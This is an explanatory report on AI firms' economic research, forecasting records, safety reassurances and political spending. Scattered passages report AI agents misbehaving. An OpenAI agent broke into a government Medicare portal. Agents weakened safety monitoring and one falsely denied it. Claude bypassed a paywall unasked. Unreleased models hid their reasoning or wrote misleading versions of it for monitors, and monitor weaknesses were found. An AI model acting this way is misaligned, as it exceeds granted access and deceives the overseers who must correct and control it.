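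Anthropic was also open about criticism. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections that the model does not yet address. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

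Still, none of the three futures contains a catastrophe, and neither does the published half of the invented grid. The company thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, which many safety researchers associate with loss of control. In the model, such systems affect only output, wages and jobs. Korinek and colleagues say plainly that they left out catastrophic risks, and an economic model cannot cover everything. But the title of the public page is a question about what "our economic future" will look like, and a reader who skips the disclaimer will see three futures in which the country gets richer.

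Anthropic has also published unwelcome findings about itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. These findings are bad news for graduates, but the study also advertises the product, since it finds that Anthropic now produces more code per person and closes more sales per representative.

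Anthropic does both research and advocacy. It says the model will inform the policies it proposes, and it has already proposed some. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says the company is "not seeking job displacement" and is working to prevent or minimise it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes to pay for measures such as a basic income if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The company chooses the questions at each stage, from building the model to proposing remedies. Publishing the model's assumptions at least lets an economist who distrusts the company change them and see how the results differ.

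### The dispute over OpenAI's research

Published studies cannot show what a company chose to withhold. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a late 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including that of Tom Cunningham in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

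OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits* reports that the company defended its work under chief economist Aaron Chatterji as rigorous. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems.

Saunders's *What OpenAI Stopped Studying* recounts more specific allegations that The New York Times later published. The journalist Jasmine Sun, again citing anonymous sources, reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had killed or sidelined several projects on subjects including AI's environmental effects, the way ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting.

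These accounts do not establish that OpenAI buried a finished study with a damaging result. Every research group drops projects, and the sources may have disagreed with ordinary decisions about priorities. However, Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* notes that Chatterji reports to Lehane, whose job includes winning political support for the company. This reporting line makes the allegations more plausible. Lehane could influence what the public learns without altering any figures, for example by approving a study of how much time ChatGPT saves office workers and declining one on how many of them it might replace.

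Anthropic's arrangement carries some of the same risk, since one of its founders directed the scenario project. Several people have publicly accused OpenAI of withholding research, whereas Anthropic has published some gloomy results. To compare the companies properly, outsiders would need a list of the studies each one started and what became of them.

### The persuasive power of *AI 2027*

Writers outside the companies also use scenarios about the future to persuade. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, often month by month. Its AI systems take over more and more of its research, and its leaders, who are racing China, are tempted to ignore signs that the systems are deceiving them. In one ending they press on and the AI kills humanity, and in the other they slow down and people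 survive. The companies now use the scenario as a reference point too, and Korinek and colleagues cite it as a benchmark for their extreme case.

Each added detail makes such a story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a plot has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about a 35 percent chance. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing, because each concrete event makes the next easier to imagine. The same is true of a company's story in which AI cures diseases and everyone shares the proceeds.

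But the dates in *AI 2027* also let readers check it. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the world had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace by September 2026. The scenario underestimated earnings, with the leading company making $38 billion a year by then, whereas Anthropic was making about $65 billion. The team behind the scenario has since changed its model and publishes regular revisions, such as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). This record supports the team's judgement about the speed of progress, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI would deceive its makers and kill everyone, which is the part of the story that most needs support.

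Their newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a future they recommend, so it is closer to advocacy. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind found the scenario's central control over computing power and research too heavy-handed, while Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI praised the plan as the most accelerationist yet set out in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) offers a rival to *AI 2027* in which AI changes society gradually, as earlier technologies did. It also explains why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

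### Were company leaders exaggerating?

For years, critics dismissed AI executives' predictions as hype. Executives have a motive to exaggerate because they sell the product, and most experts have expected slower progress. Specialists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring forecasting survey, gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set that includes some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

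In March 2025, Todd argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and in October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

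Some of their predictions failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such claims, judged him probably wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction of an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No such AI had arrived by then.

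However, the accusation that company leaders exaggerated the speed of technical progress has held up badly. Leaders can see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they had good reason to know more than outsiders. Anyone who dismissed their forecasts as sales talk would have made a larger error than someone who believed them but allowed for delays.

This vindication has limits. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate during any period of rapid progress, and 18 months is a short test. A delay from six months to 18 months matters a great deal to a legislature deciding whether it has time to hold hearings. Todd also found no large effects on employment or GDP so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The leaders' record on technical progress therefore does not show that they are right about mass unemployment or that their safeguards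 will work.

Forecasters outside the companies sometimes did well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results on several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

### What makes foresight checkable

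Epoch AI could score those answers because the survey named a test and a date. Amodei's claim about code had a deadline, but it was unclear whose code he meant, and nobody was counting all of it. A checkable forecast needs a date, a probability and an event that people can recognise when it happens. It also needs somebody to compare it with the result.

The probability matters because a single outcome rarely proves a cautious forecast wrong. If an executive says there is a 70 percent chance that AI will do a certain job by 2028, and it does not, the executive may only have been unlucky. Over many forecasts, events given a 70 percent chance should happen about seven times in ten. Scorers often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A 95 percent forecast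 scores 0.0025 if the event happens and about 0.90 if it does not. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence therefore get worse scores on average.

Little in OpenAI's policy paper can be tested as a forecast, because a proposal for a national investment fund is not a prediction. Anthropic's scenarios can be tested only in part. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, so no single outcome for the economy in 2030 could prove the set wrong. But the model does predict what should follow from a given level of AI ability and use. If AI took over knowledge work as fast as in the extreme scenario and unemployment barely moved, the model would have failed. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two could show which scenario is unfolding. The technical paper suggests it may take longer, since almost all of the difference between the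 scenarios appears after 2027.

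## How do AI firms reassure the public, and does the record bear them out?

A reassurance message is a public statement meant to lower concern about a technology or to show that its maker has the danger under control. Some are predictions, which later events can prove wrong. Others are promises, which a company can keep or break, or claims about the present, which someone with enough access could check now. An executive who says "our safeguards will keep pace" is doing all three by predicting how fast AI will improve, promising to work on the safeguards and implying that they are adequate now.

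### Five common reassurances

**Gradual release lets society adapt.** In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand powerful AI and adjust to it. For this prediction to come true, each release must be a small enough advance on the last, and come long enough after it, for laws and habits to change. The public must also encounter each new capability at about the same time as the company, because people cannot adapt to a system they know nothing about.

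**Safeguards are in place.** When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had switched on stronger protections against the use of its models to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This claim about the present was true if the protections ran wherever people used the model and stopped most serious attempts at such misuse. Outsiders can try to defeat the filters on a public chatbot, but they cannot see where else the company uses the model.

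**Jobs will change rather than vanish.** Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in May 2025 that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to an AI. That is limited comfort, since a person who loses a job to a better-equipped rival is still out of work. The claim that jobs will change rather than vanish would be true if new work appeared about as fast as old work disappeared, at similar pay and for the same people. No large effects on employment have appeared so far, which is consistent with the claim. But also in May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, so the industry has no single message on jobs.

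**The benefits outweigh the danger.** Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. This claim combines a prediction with a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and it depends heavily on whether delay makes AI safer. If AI would save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives on average, out of eight billion. Andreessen would be right if the delay did not change that risk.

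**Critics are "doomers".** A doomer, in the dismissive sense, is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar complaint before the current boom, in July 2017, when he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. Dismissing critics doesn't make the risk any smaller, so it should reassure the public only if the critics' arguments are bad. The label is also awkward for the industry, because in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though such warnings may also be commercially useful.

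### The speed of Anthropic's research

If each AI model helps to build the next, the gaps between models may shrink, and gradual release would then give society less time to adapt. Anthropic monitors this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, and not from faster growth in computing power.

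In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It showed a private version to METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

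The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and it mattered only because the policy's threshold was two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February report, accepting the company's conclusion about this risk but finding that the report did not adequately support it.

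The public wording may also have misled readers. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably picture researchers getting slightly less than twice as much done in a day. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must speed up by much more than that for the overall rate of AI progress to double. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those count equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour.

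In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model is deliberately simple. Still, a modest-sounding company-wide number is compatible with a drastic change in how the company's researchers work.

In November METR published a fuller study based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Using benchmark scores alone, its main estimate was 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for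 about 80 percent of the acceleration.

These figures do not quite establish whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the policy compares current progress with the company's fastest sustained past rate, and METR acknowledged that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic had crossed it. The company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

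Readers cannot check METR's conclusion for themselves. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

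Anthropic's August statement accurately reported its central estimate but left out the company's own doubt where it mattered most. That omission is far from proof that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. The company gave the private version to METR, an outside evaluator, and did not use its right of redaction to stop METR from publishing the discrepancy. Exxon, by contrast, spent years publicly casting doubt on warming that its own scientists had forecast.

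The general finding was also already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Amodei urged the industry to slow down in an essay published on September 12, during METR's visit, while his own company was speeding up.

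### Safeguards outside the public product

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these chats from May 2025, when the company announced its stronger protections, until April 2026. This does not mean that any contractor asked for such help. But when a company says that its safeguards are in place, most people will assume that it means everywhere, and for those 11 months the reassurance did not hold for a large amount of use.

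The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. The company also used the report to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how much the company disclosed voluntarily, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

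Outside reviewers could not rule that out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but reviewers who rely on a company's own report can test its reasoning much better than its facts.

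In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

The agent got into the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a search through billions of past agent runs, and on September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay suggests weak monitoring, which better tools might fix. During the second, the agency responsible for the server was still unaware of a breach that OpenAI knew about.

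The government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

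OpenAI seems to have told the government more than it told the public about whether its model wrote to the server. In its email, OpenAI said the model had created a small test file there. Two weeks later Albanese said the agent had written files to the server, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. One test file probably did no harm, but anyone judging how serious a break-in was would want to know whether the intruder could change the system as well as read it.

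OpenAI has disclosed many other incidents. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases on October 20 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said harmless over-persistence might be the cause, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

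The safety groups METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Anthropic has had comparable trouble. During an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do.

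A list of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the company searched. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old records, so a company that never looked would have had a shorter list and a better reputation. The disclosures undermine any general claim that the safeguards work, but they are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of a company that publishes nothing.

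### What employees believe

Gradual release cannot prepare people for the most capable models if those models never reach the public. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be made public safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

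OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Medicare case supports this claim, since the agent that broke into the portal was never on sale. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources are unnamed, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies' leaders weren't telling the public that all was well, either. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The larger gap was in the evidence available to the public, who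 could learn that insiders were worried but not which tests the models had failed or how badly.

*AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, June 2026) predicted that the companies would drop their frightening language before going public, because investors had privately asked founders to stop scaring customers. The claim about investors is second-hand, and Anthropic did not behave as predicted. Amodei called for a slowdown about two months before the company's listing and repeated the message when it went public.

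### Promises, and who can change them

Critics call it ethics washing when a company talks about ethics to improve its image or delay regulation without changing its conduct. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, popularised the charge in 2019, complaining that the group had removed the "red lines" from its guidelines under pressure from industry. Safety washing is the equivalent for safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues applied the term to research. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable, which lets a developer present ordinary product improvement as progress on safety.

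A company is safety-washing if its safety claims change its reputation without changing what it does, so the useful evidence is about money, staff and decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following May, saying it was integrating the work into its wider research. Fortune later reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Although the promise included a specific figure, nobody outside the company could measure whether OpenAI kept it. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

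A pledge binds a company to the extent that other people can tell when the company breaks it, breaking it has consequences for the company, and the company cannot change it alone. The pledges below are invented, but the first two resemble many real ones.

| Pledge | Who can tell if the company breaks it? | What happens then? |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Nobody | Nothing |
| "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" | Mainly the company, which judges its own safeguards | Bad publicity, unless the company changes the pledge first |
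| "We will publish the evaluator's full findings by March 1" | Anyone | Bad publicity, and the evaluator can object |
| A legal duty to publish the findings by March 1 | Anyone, including a regulator | A fine or a court order |

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in the original version of its scaling policy in September 2023, was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

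Kaplan may be right about the consequences, since a pause by one cautious company could leave the lead to less cautious ones. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as a legislator who thought a law could wait, lost that assurance when the company changed its mind. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. In November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No rule required the delay, so the company is free to end it early.

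The law can make a voluntary promise partly binding. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Investors can also sue over false statements in stock market filings, so companies have a strong reason to be careful in them. In August, Anthropic wrote for the general public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Less than three months later, it warned in its filing that it might be about to cross its own threshold.

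## Who pays for the ads, influencers and talk shows, and can audiences tell?

Many people hear about AI through television ads, social media and talk shows, where companies face looser rules about what they claim than in their stock market filings, which few people read. US election law requires some disclosure, mainly of who paid for a message, but how much a viewer can find out depends on the route the money took.

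### From donor to message

Disclosure rules differ at each step between a donor and the audience. Suppose an AI investor wants to help elect a sympathetic member of Congress. The investor gives money to a super PAC, which passes it to a second super PAC with a different name. The second super PAC pays an agency to make an ad and buy television time for it. The investor could instead give to an advocacy nonprofit, and the agency could also pay influencers.

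| Step | What the public can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives to a super PAC | The donor's name and the amount, from reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Who funded the donor, if the donor is a nonprofit |
| A donor gives to an advocacy nonprofit | Usually nothing | The donor's name |
| A super PAC pays an agency | The agency's name and the amount | Often, the firms and people the agency pays in turn |
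| The ad appears | The name of the committee that paid | The donors behind the committee |
| An influencer posts the message | Often nothing | Who paid, and whether anyone did |

These nonprofits are "social welfare" organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) explains that they do not have to disclose their donors. Political or advocacy spending by such groups is known as dark money. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must list it as a donor, but public records usually do not show who funded the nonprofit.

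In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, filed a complaint with the FEC about American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs backed by AI investors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each had directed more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations. The payments came to over $10 million in four months. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their official locations. If the allegation is right, the public knows how much the super PACs paid the corporations but not who made the ads.

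Influencers face the loosest rules. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose when a company pays them to recommend a product, but no equally clear federal rule covers paid political opinions.

### The networks and their donors

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. It has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the venture firm's two founders. Their names are on record because Leading the Future is itself a super PAC. Koltai found that $40 million of the roughly $52 million it had paid out by the start of November was split equally between Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

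Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. According to FEC filings, its central nonprofit, Public First Action, gave $24.3 million to three super PACs. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

As a result, the network that wants less regulation is more open about its main donors than the one that wants more. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and the other $60 million or more came from donors the group does not have to name. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which promotes its cause to the public and can keep its donors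 secret too.

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. If a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $40 million on policy work and $20 million on elections, a restricted gift of $40 million can pay for all the policy work. The group can then spend the whole $60 million on elections without breaking the restriction. But if the group would not have done the policy work without the gift, the gift frees no money. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without seeing Public First Action's budget.

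Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a more visible route by giving $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

Meta has its own committees, which focus on state politics. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, for races around the country, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta". The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races, partly through two newer committees, one for each party. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that other AI super PACs, on both sides of the regulation debate, have put money into state elections. State contests matter to AI companies because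 California and New York passed AI safety laws while Congress was still debating one.

### What they spent in the 2026 elections

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The total excludes state races, where Meta spent most of its political money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined AI and cryptocurrency spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto groups.

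The $79 million is about 2 percent of the $4.0 billion that outside groups reported spending on congressional races by November 13, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026). AI money made up a larger share of outside spending in the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, between 6 and 7 percent of all outside spending on those races.

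Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million. It counts what AI companies and their leaders gave to super PACs and dark-money groups, whereas White's tracker counts what super PACs spent on races. Committees also pay staff, run ads that support no candidate and save for the next election. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of this election.

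More than a quarter of the $79 million went on one primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge's total for the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it.

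After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close contests. Five days before the general election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

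A super PAC can claim a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods the AI donors followed, reported a rate of about 92 percent. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Spending on ads made with AI is easy to confuse with spending by the AI industry. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers ads that campaigns made using AI tools, and Nieman Lab later reported a total of $187 million for the whole election. These totals can include a candidate's AI-generated fake video of an opponent even if the candidate received no money from the AI industry, and they leave out industry-funded ads made without AI.

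### Campaign ads that leave out AI

Koltai, writing for the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads funded by AI interests often do not mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads.

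Public First's committees also changed their message to suit the audience. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred, again without mentioning AI. An ad from one of the two networks, described in a June article carried by ArcaMax, praises Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for standing up to big drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

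The networks want to elect people who will vote their way on AI, so they use whatever argument wins votes. Voters who dislike AI might also turn against a candidate if they knew AI investors were supporting them. As a result, viewers cannot easily recognise the sponsor's interest. Someone who reads "Jobs and Democracy PAC" at the end of an ad might well guess that a trade union paid for it. To find out who did, they would have to search the FEC's records, find Public First Action and then learn from other sources that Anthropic is one of its donors.

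However, an ad about drug prices contains nothing about the dangers of AI, so it isn't an industry-sponsored narrative about AI, even though AI money paid for it. A large part of the networks' election spending therefore probably did little to directly change what voters think about the technology. It more likely influenced politicians, who usually know who is spending money in their races.

Some of the best disclosure rules cover ads that hardly mention AI. Messages that do discuss AI often come from nonprofits and influencers, whose sponsors are harder to identify.

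### Paid influencers

On April 1, 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle posted a video of herself in front of an American flag and told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. WIRED traced the money to Build American AI.

The video was part of a wider campaign that a marketing firm called SM4 invited creators to join. One of the people SM4 approached was a WIRED journalist, who then wrote about the campaign. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reproduces part of the article. Build American AI supplied sample lines in which the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI and might take children's personal data. One of them ends with "In the AI innovation race,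 I'm Team USA!!!"

The script is a clear case of the race frame, with a rival, a threat to the family and a reason to build faster. It also misleads in a way an ordinary ad does not, because an influencer who reads this line pretends to have discovered the danger independently. An advertising label would tell followers that somebody paid, but without the sponsor's name they still would not know that people with large investments in AI had an interest in the message.

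### The Urban Legend investigation

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, describes a larger and more secretive operation. The November 2026 investigation concludes that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles about AI. The posts belonged to at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year, and most gave no sign of sponsorship. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so it has an interest in finding misconduct. Model Republic has released its data, so others can check its work.

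Dowdell's evidence comes from the links in the posts. A reader who clicked on one usually passed through an address at mycreator.studio for a fraction of a second before reaching the article. The address contained a code that identified the influencer and the campaign. A marketing firm needs such a code if it pays each influencer by clicks or sign-ups.

Several clues connect the address, mycreator.studio, to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company. Many of the links tagged the final web address with "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain that Urban Legend used, and links from that domain had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. In an archived copy of its terms from December 2023, Urban Legend promised to pay creators for the clicks and sign-ups they generated. The company declined to comment.

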